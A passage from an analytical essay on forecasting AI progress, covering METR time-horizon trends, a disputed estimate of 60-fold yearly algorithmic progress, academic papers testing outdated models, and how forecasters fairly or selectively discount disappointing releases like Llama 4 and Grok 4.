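Time horizons are more vulnerable, because few tasks are hard enough to challenge the newest models. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the record holder at the time, using only its private tasks. The horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Most of Claude's drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

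METR also suspects that it overestimates how long its longest tasks take people. Its time estimates are noisy, so the highest ones are likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The last model in the trend therefore has the least certain score, and it also has a large influence on the slope.

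### One month and one developer

METR's figures from the summer of 2025 show how easily a few records can mislead. OpenAI's o3 came out on 16 April with a horizon of 1.54 hours, xAI's Grok 4 on 9 July with 1.83 hours, and GPT-5 on 7 August with 2.28 hours. Each was a record. The doubling time between any two models is

doubling time = time between releases × ln 2 / ln(later horizon / earlier horizon)

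| From | To | Days between | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Grok 4 | 84 | 1.19 times | 11 months |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 1.48 times | 6.5 months |
| Grok 4 | GPT-5 | 29 | 1.25 times | 3 months |

In July, a trend based on the two latest records, o3 and Grok 4, would have shown a doubling time of 11 months, a sharp slowdown. A month later, replacing Grok 4 with GPT-5 would have restored the old doubling time of about seven months, while comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 could have suggested a dramatic acceleration. The estimates are also sensitive to tiny revisions. METR's later table moves the horizons of o3 and Grok 4 by less than two minutes each, and this alone lengthens the doubling time between them from 11 months to 13.

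The error bars are so wide that such comparisons are nearly useless. If the errors in the two models' time horizons were independent, METR's 95% intervals would be consistent with a true change from o3 to Grok 4 of anything from a fall of more than half to a threefold rise.

The errors aren't independent, however, because the models attempt the same tasks. If METR happened to choose tasks that were easy for their length, every model's horizon would be too long. METR's original paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), therefore expresses more confidence in the slope of the long-run trend than in any single model's horizon. It estimates a doubling time of 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

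A slope drawn through two models released twelve weeks apart is unreliable, even if the models share errors. With a correlation as high as 0.8 between the errors for o3 and Grok 4, the true change could be anything from a 28% fall to an 87% rise. That range includes both a decline at the frontier and a doubling time of three months.

A longer series is much less sensitive to Grok 4. In METR's original estimates, six models set records in 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. A line through all six gives a doubling time of 146 days. Removing Grok 4 leaves it at 146 days, while removing Claude Opus 4.5 instead lengthens it to 177 days. Grok 4 has little effect because it is near the middle of the series and close to the line, whereas Opus 4.5 is at the end and well above the line. For forecasters, the latest record is therefore a bigger concern than whether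 to count xAI, even when a leading developer set that record.

Six records are still very few. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. The estimated growth rate also depends on the start date and the tasks. With the original tasks, METR found a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024. With the revised tasks, the figures were 131 and 89 days. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replaces METR's two steps, estimating horizons and then fitting a trend, with a single model, and finds that several shapes of growth fit the data about equally well. A forecaster can be fairly sure that horizons have grown quickly, but much less sure that the growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

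### When only followers publish the data

Researchers who study how much compute a given ability requires face the opposite problem, because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. The sample therefore consists largely of models from companies that publish their methods or whose compute outsiders can easily estimate, and many of these companies are trailing developers.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, also uses record-only fitting. It estimates "catch-up" progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of ability that some earlier model had already reached. For each level, the study fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, so the records are for the least compute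 instead of the highest ability.

The result was that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found a fall of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review on the forum where the MIRI study appeared, lists two other estimates close to threefold, Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a figure of about threefold from Gundlach and colleagues.

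In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were mainly responsible for the high figure. People widely believed that Meta and xAI had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. If a wasteful model is the first in the sample to reach a level, later models look like huge improvements. The critic proposed separate estimates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

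One of the study's existing tests could check this by removing one model at a time and recalculating the slope at each level of ability. Llama 3.1 405B was on the efficiency frontier at only one level, where Grok 3 had more influence on the slope. Three other levels included neither model and still had reductions of about 17-fold, 26-fold and 17-fold a year.

The author then removed both disputed models and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell from about 58-fold a year to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded that the original claim was wrong and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, but added that the drop in the average was large for removing only two data points and was probably due to Grok 3 alone.

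The critic's other objections are stronger. The estimates for different levels of ability ranged from 1.15-fold a year to more than 19,000-fold, and adding Grok 4 produced figures in the billions or higher. No real process behaves like that, so some of the lines must have been fitted to too few models. Later models are also more likely to have been tuned for the tests. Reasoning models use much more compute while answering, so comparing training compute alone exaggerates how much less compute the ability now requires.

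Removing models one at a time can't show the effect of models that were never in the sample. The author acknowledged this weakness. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, but no good estimate of its compute existed. If o1 had been included, Grok 3 might not have been an efficiency record, and the slope at that level would have been gentler.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a leader reaches some level of capability with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and doesn't disclose it. Four months later a follower reaches the same level with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and eight months after that another company needs only 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute required fell fourfold over the year, but an estimate that leaves out the leader shows a 20-fold fall in eight months, which is 89-fold a year. That estimate is more than twenty times too high, even though both published figures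 are correct.

Missing models can bias the estimate in either direction. If leaders also made the most compute-efficient later models and kept their compute secret, the true decline would be faster than the measured one, and the critic thought this was more common. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold, and that interval is a better guide than the number in the title.

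The critic and the author disagreed less than their argument suggested. The critic predicted that by September 2026 some model would match DeepSeek V3.2-Exp with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a nearly 13-fold reduction in a year, and the author also thought this quite likely. The prediction used scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which has since changed several times, so the current scores can't settle it.

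### Academic papers that test old models

Researchers outside the AI companies often test old or cheap models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far these models were from the frontier. They searched a database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that tested language models in applied fields such as medicine, law, programming, education and science. They used a language model to extract details from these papers and checked a sample by hand.

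One analysis compared the ECI of the best model tested in each paper with that of the best model available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers that could be scored. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the model that most often ranked as the best tested in papers from early 2026. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general, not just the models tested.

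The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored. Researchers who reported a date may have been more careful than average, but the assumed date also matters a lot. If testing usually took place a year before publication, the median gap for the whole sample falls to 3.83 points.

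For someone reading a paper on the day it comes out, the relevant comparison is with the best model available that day. The median gap is then 14.84 points, about a year of progress at the recent pace. Much of that gap comes from the ordinary delay of academic publishing rather than poor choices by the researchers.

The gap also grew by about 4 points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor concluded that researchers were adopting new models more slowly than companies released them. But faster progress at the frontier would widen the gap even if researchers' habits stayed the same, since a nine-month lag put them 4.5 points behind at the old pace and puts them 10.5 points behind at the new one.

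Weak settings can make the results even less representative. Only 21% of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. A forecaster who reads that "AI" failed at diagnosis may be reading about an old model that answered without reasoning, search or other tools. But Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model. They also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones.

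These papers can still be good evidence about the models they tested. If a model from 2024 passes a test, the best current model very probably can too, so an older model's success is much stronger evidence about the frontier than its failure.

### Matching the sample to the question

| Question | Models to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What can the best system do? | Record-setting models, plus unreleased ones where results exist | Luck in the latest record |
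| What can a typical system do? | All widely used models, weighted by use | Counting many small models that few people use |
| How fast is a fixed ability getting cheaper? | Every model at that level with known compute or price | Missing the leader that got there first |
| How soon will a dangerous ability spread? | The best open-weight models, tested on that ability | Relying on general scores or average developers |

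Epoch AI's data suggests that ordinary models have recently improved about as much as the best ones. The median score was 142.8 for July and August 2025 and 155.2 for the same months of 2026, a rise of 12.4 points. The top score among new models in those months rose by 11.6 points, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 5. This is only a rough comparison, since Epoch AI doesn't score every release or count each model's users.

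Models from trailing developers are often the right ones for studying the cost of a fixed ability, since much of those developers' work is making existing abilities cheaper. Open-weight models have a further advantage when the data are prices, because several companies can offer the same model and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. The price of a closed model can also change because its owner changes the profit margin. One of the estimates of roughly threefold annual progress uses only open models for this reason.

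How soon a dangerous ability spreads depends on the first developer to release it, so having more developers makes an early release more likely. Suppose each follower takes six months on average to match a leader's hacking ability and publish the model, with a standard deviation of two months. The first release then comes after about 4.9 months on average with two followers, and about 2.9 months with ten. A rushed developer that skips safety testing may be the first, even if its model is poor at everything else and would never appear in a trend of frontier progress.

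## How can a fair discount be told from a convenient one?

Choosing which models to count in a forecast can bias the result, often without the forecaster noticing. Motivated exclusion is leaving out data because of the conclusion it supports rather than how it was produced. One forecaster might exclude Llama 4 because Meta trained Maverick with very little compute, which is a reason based on how the model was made. Another might exclude it only because it would spoil a rising trend. Both may cite the low compute in public, so it is more useful to examine how people discount results than to guess at their motives.

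### Excuses on both sides

People who expect fast progress can blame every failure on bad execution. When Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz denied in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* that the scaling of models and data was over, and argued that "sheer size will not save" a developer that executes badly. Three months later, in *Grok 4 Various Things*, Mowshowitz explained Grok 4 similarly, writing that xAI had probably scaled up its reinforcement learning (RL) without a good plan and that "one team's failure to execute does not mean it can't be done".

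The same post quotes Bogdan Cirstea, who drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Cirstea wrote that if xAI really had put as much compute into RL as into pretraining, the result warranted "a heavy update downwards" on the value of RL. Either reading could have been right. But a forecaster who blames execution in April, in July and the next time too will never learn from a failure.

People who expect a plateau can treat every failure as evidence for it and explain away every success. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, has written about most of the models in this dispute. In February 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that pure scaling had failed, and cited the errors of Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2, as perhaps the most significant sign. In April, *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*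 said of Llama 4 that "Meta did an experiment, and the experiment didn't work". In September, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* described Grok 4 as "only moderately better" than Grok 2 after 100 times as much training.

Andriy Burkov, whom Willison (2025) quoted that April, made a similar argument. He took GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 as proof that making a model larger "no longer provides benefits" unless the developer also trains it to reason with reinforcement learning.

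Marcus fairly complained that prominent commentators never adjusted their timelines for these failures and took their views from companies with a stake in the answer. Marcus's own case also included GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so it didn't depend on trailing developers. But in July 2025 Marcus had published the essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. Neurosymbolic AI, the approach Marcus favours, combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs. Marcus therefore treated Grok 4's strengths as support for neurosymbolic AI in July and its weaknesses as evidence against scaling in September. The two claims are compatible, but a reader who accepts both can't count anything about Grok 4 in favour of scaling.

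### How honest choices add up

Psychologists have studied this problem closely, because for years they had similar freedom in analysing experiments. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn generated 15,000 samples of random numbers for each of several scenarios. The samples contained no real effect, so a conventional test should have found one only 5% of the time. The researchers then took some common liberties in analysing them.

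| Liberty | False effects found |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Choose between two outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Choose whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Choose whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Dropping a condition is the closest parallel to leaving out a developer. Forecasters seldom run significance tests on AI models, so these percentages don't apply to forecasts, but several small liberties can add up there too.

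Simmons and colleagues also looked at how psychologists exclude outliers. In about 30 articles on reaction times, some researchers discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, others discarded those faster than 300, and others used cutoffs in between. None of these rules was necessarily wrong, so each was easy to justify. Bad execution is an equally flexible reason to exclude a result. Even successful training runs include mistakes, so a forecaster who looks for one after a disappointing run will usually find it.

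Most people who do this aren't cheating. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted dropping participants or conditions to get a significant result. They had thought it wrong only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

Someone can make the mistake even with a single analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that an analyst may try only one approach but would have chosen another if the data had come out differently. Gelman (2014) lists the rules for including and excluding cases among these choices in *Questions about too good to be true*. A forecaster who sees Grok 4 disappoint may remember that xAI is a young company in a hurry, but might have remembered its 200,000 chips instead if Grok 4 had been excellent.

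Grok 4 offered many such choices, starting with how to measure it.

| Measure | Grok 4 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 15.9% | 8.6% for the next best model |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2025 | 73 | 70 for o3 |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 109 minutes | 94 minutes for o3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 146.9 | 147.1 for o3 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | 20 minutes for o3 |
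| FrontierMath | 12–14% | 19% for o4-mini |
| Yupp, a site where users vote on answers | 66th place | Below Grok 3 |

Someone could quote the first two rows to call Grok 4 a great success, or the last two to call it a failure, and give a respectable defence of either choice. For example, Yupp's operators blamed Grok 4's low ranking on its slow answers, although Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4.5 was extremely slow and had the site's highest score.

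One remedy is to report the results of every reasonable analysis. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) propose listing all the analyses that are justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant, and then plotting their results together. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds under most of the analyses or only a few. An analyst can still draw up a biased list, but others can see the list and object to it.

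Estimates of how quickly time horizons double give a rough curve of this kind. They range from 89 to 177 days, depending on the tasks, the start date and the models. All of them imply rapid growth, but the fastest rate is about twice the slowest. Leaving Grok 4 out of the 2025 records makes no difference.

### When a bad result changes the label

A forecaster can also exclude results by reclassifying the developer. After Llama 4, Mowshowitz moved Meta from the group with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek to the group of labs "clearly not on the frontier". That was a reasonable way to lower expectations of Meta's next model. But it would be circular to use the new label to dismiss Llama 4 itself, because Llama 4 was the reason for the label. If every developer that fell short stopped counting as a frontier developer, no result could count against the trend.

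Counting only fast-improving developers as frontier developers can hide much of a slowdown. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers' models improve by an average of 14 ECI points in a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a forecaster counts only developers that gain at least 10. About 79% qualify, and their average gain is 15.8 points. Then average progress across all developers halves, to 7 points a year. Only 27% now qualify, but their average gain is still 13.1 points. The forecaster therefore measures a slowdown of 17%, although progress across all developers slowed by 50%.

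The slowdown shows up mostly as a drop in the number of developers that still qualify, so a forecaster who uses such a label should track that number. Published lists of leading companies got shorter. Mowshowitz named five in April 2025 and referred to a "big three" in July, and by the spring of 2026 Second Thoughts described only OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the pace. The lists had different purposes, and the best models kept improving quickly, so the shorter lists weren't evidence of a slowdown at the frontier. They do matter for other questions, such as how often spending on a leading model succeeds. Second Thoughts counted five companies that could afford to develop one and judged that three of them were spending the money without success. An estimate of the success rate has to include all five.

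xAI's record in 2026 shows how quickly a label can go out of date. In a forum exchange that May, one participant wrote that xAI was "no longer a frontier lab", because all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left and the company had not produced a frontier model in some time. Another replied that xAI might be only three months behind, not seven. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.5 fourth.

The first participant's reasons were not circular, because the departures and the earlier models were known before Grok 4.5 came out. It was fair to use them to predict a weak release, but someone who made that prediction should count Grok 4.5 as evidence against it. It would be unfair to count xAI as a frontier developer again in July and still leave out its weak models from the spring, because that would include only its successes.

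Second Thoughts was harsher about Meta, saying it had "never managed to produce a cutting-edge general-purpose model" and that there was no obvious reason to expect one. The first claim is doubtful, since Llama 3.1 405B had matched the best closed model on the ECI in 2024. The second looked weaker by October, when Muse Wonder Full came within two points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The essay cited dysfunction and turnover among leaders, but Meta had already replaced the organisation behind Llama 4, so those causes were partly out of date. A discount based on a developer's staff or management should lapse when they change.

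### Five tests

The first test of a discount is whether the forecaster stated the rule before seeing the result. Before GPT-5, Greenblatt wrote down which time horizons would raise or lower the odds of very fast progress. The forum user who took Grok 4 as a sign of diminishing returns also said in advance that a similar GPT-5 would strengthen the case. Marcus has warned of a wall since March 2022, earlier than almost anyone, but has been less clear about what would count as success. In April 2025, he said Meta and others had failed because they had not built a "GPT-5 level" model. In September, after GPT-5 had been released, he said it too fell short, partly because nobody believed it was artificial general intelligence.

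A fair rule also depends on the causes of a result, not on the score. A forecaster could in principle learn about compute, data, staffing and testing time without knowing how the model performed. Haste is a fair reason for a discount if the evidence is a shortened test schedule, but not if the only evidence is that the model was bad.

The next test is whether the forecaster would have discounted a good result too. A forecaster can fairly discount only the failures, since an error-prone developer's successes can deserve more weight than its failures. But by conservation of expected evidence, the forecaster must then expect frequent failures, and can check that expectation against the developer's record. In the earlier worked example, a developer that botches half its runs has only a 13% chance of disappointing at most once in four releases, compared with 58% for a reliable developer. A record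 that good should therefore make the forecaster much more doubtful of the discount.

Evidence of the alleged mistake should also come from somewhere other than the disappointing score. Llama 4's leaderboard result meets this test because Interconnects' *Llama 4* found the switch of models in Meta's own announcement.

A rumour about Llama 4 is an example of weaker evidence. An anonymous post accused Meta of blending test data into training and said that its vice president of AI had resigned for similar reasons. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* repeated the story but warned that it might be bait. Marcus found the accusation plausible and thought that the vice president Joelle Pineau's resignation fitted it "awfully well". But Pineau had announced her departure on 1 April, four days before Llama 4's release, and people resign for many reasons. Mowshowitz assumed that the accusation was probably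 false.

The last test is whether the conclusion still holds when the forecaster puts the excluded data back. Simmons and colleagues wanted to require psychologists who dropped observations to also report the results with them included. They accepted that some exclusions are necessary, but wanted readers to see which findings depended on them. Leaving Grok 4 out of the time-horizon trend passes this test. Leaving Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B out of the MIRI estimate of efficiency progress passes less clearly, because the average fell by about a quarter while the median stayed the same.

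### Three cases

A comment on Mowshowitz's Llama 4 post is a good example of a fair discount. The commenter calculated Maverick's training compute from Meta's figures, found it was about a hundredth of that of recent frontier models, and concluded that Maverick's abilities were "unsurprising and prompt no updates". The commenter added that a strong model from so little compute would have been good news about Meta's competence. The discount is fair because it gives a cause, anyone can check the reasoning, and it specifies what a good result would have meant.

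The comment came after Maverick's release, so it doesn't fully pass the test of timing for that model, but it does for Behemoth. In April, the commenter noted that Behemoth would use only 35% more compute than Meta's largest model of the year before. So when Meta delayed Behemoth in May, there was already a good reason on record not to treat Behemoth as a test of scaling.

Mowshowitz's discount of Grok 4 is a more mixed case. He applied a general rule that models from outside Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to do better on benchmarks than in use, which reduced the weight of Grok 4's record scores as well as its failures. He still counted the result as evidence, calling it "somewhat bearish" for progress through RL.

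The evidence for a discount can be weak. Mowshowitz suggested that xAI had rushed, had no good plan for its compute and lacked rich enough training environments, but inferred most of this from the company's reputation and the model's behaviour. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI had not published a model card or described how it built Grok 4, so outsiders could not check these claims. Unverified suspicions like these justify giving a result less weight, as Mowshowitz did, but not ignoring it.

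In the third case, Marcus gave a failure full weight, which is the reverse of discounting a success. *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026) described the troubles of Meta and xAI as two more "colossally expensive experiments" that had failed. For xAI, the main evidence was Musk's admission that the company "was not built right first time around", a cause specific to xAI. If Musk was right, xAI's results were a poor test of scaling, because a badly built company would probably disappoint whether or not scaling worked.

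Marcus's earlier examples have a similar problem, since neither run increased compute as much as its description suggests. The September essay called Llama 4's largest model "much larger than its predecessor", which is true of its total parameters, but Meta used only about 1.4 times as much compute to train it. The essay's figure of a hundredfold increase in compute from Grok 2 to Grok 4 also looks too high. If Grok 3 used 15 times Grok 2's compute, and Grok 4 used at most 1.8 times Grok 3's, as xAI's chart implies, the total increase was at most 27-fold.

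The argument also fails when the forecaster includes the leaders, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept improving their models while Meta and xAI struggled. Marcus's narrower claim, that compute alone would not be enough, has held up better. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress, in which algorithms mattered more than compute, is far stronger evidence for that claim than anything that happened at xAI.

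### Evidence that insiders can't publish

People inside AI companies can object that these tests favour public evidence. The best evidence about a failed run, such as training logs, abandoned designs and conversations with the engineers, is usually confidential. Mowshowitz's post on Llama 4 relied partly on private confirmation from "other reliable sources". Such sources are often right. Other reporting broadly agreed with SemiAnalysis's anonymous sources on Behemoth, and LeCun confirmed the fudging of Llama 4's benchmark results, which outsiders could only suspect nine months earlier. A forecaster who ignored all private information would have been slower to understand both cases.

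This is a good reason for insiders to trust their own discounts, but a weaker one for others to trust those discounts, because insiders often have an interest in the answer. Employees may prefer blaming a former manager to blaming a method their company depends on, and a rival's staff may enjoy calling a competitor careless.

An outsider can treat an insider's statement as evidence and ask how likely the insider would be to make it if it were false. In the earlier example, the outsider saw a 30% chance that returns had fallen, and raised it to 39% after a failure by a developer that botches half its runs. Suppose an insider then says that the run was botched. If insiders say this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the outsider's estimate should drop back to 31%. If they instead say it 60% of the time when it is false, the estimate should drop only to 37%.

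Insiders can earn more trust without revealing secrets by publishing forecasts before a release. They can state how likely they think the release is to disappoint, and which later result would show that the problem was the developer and not the method. Outsiders can't inspect the reasons behind a forecast, but they can check whether it came true. After several forecasts, they will have a track record that doesn't depend on the insider's word.
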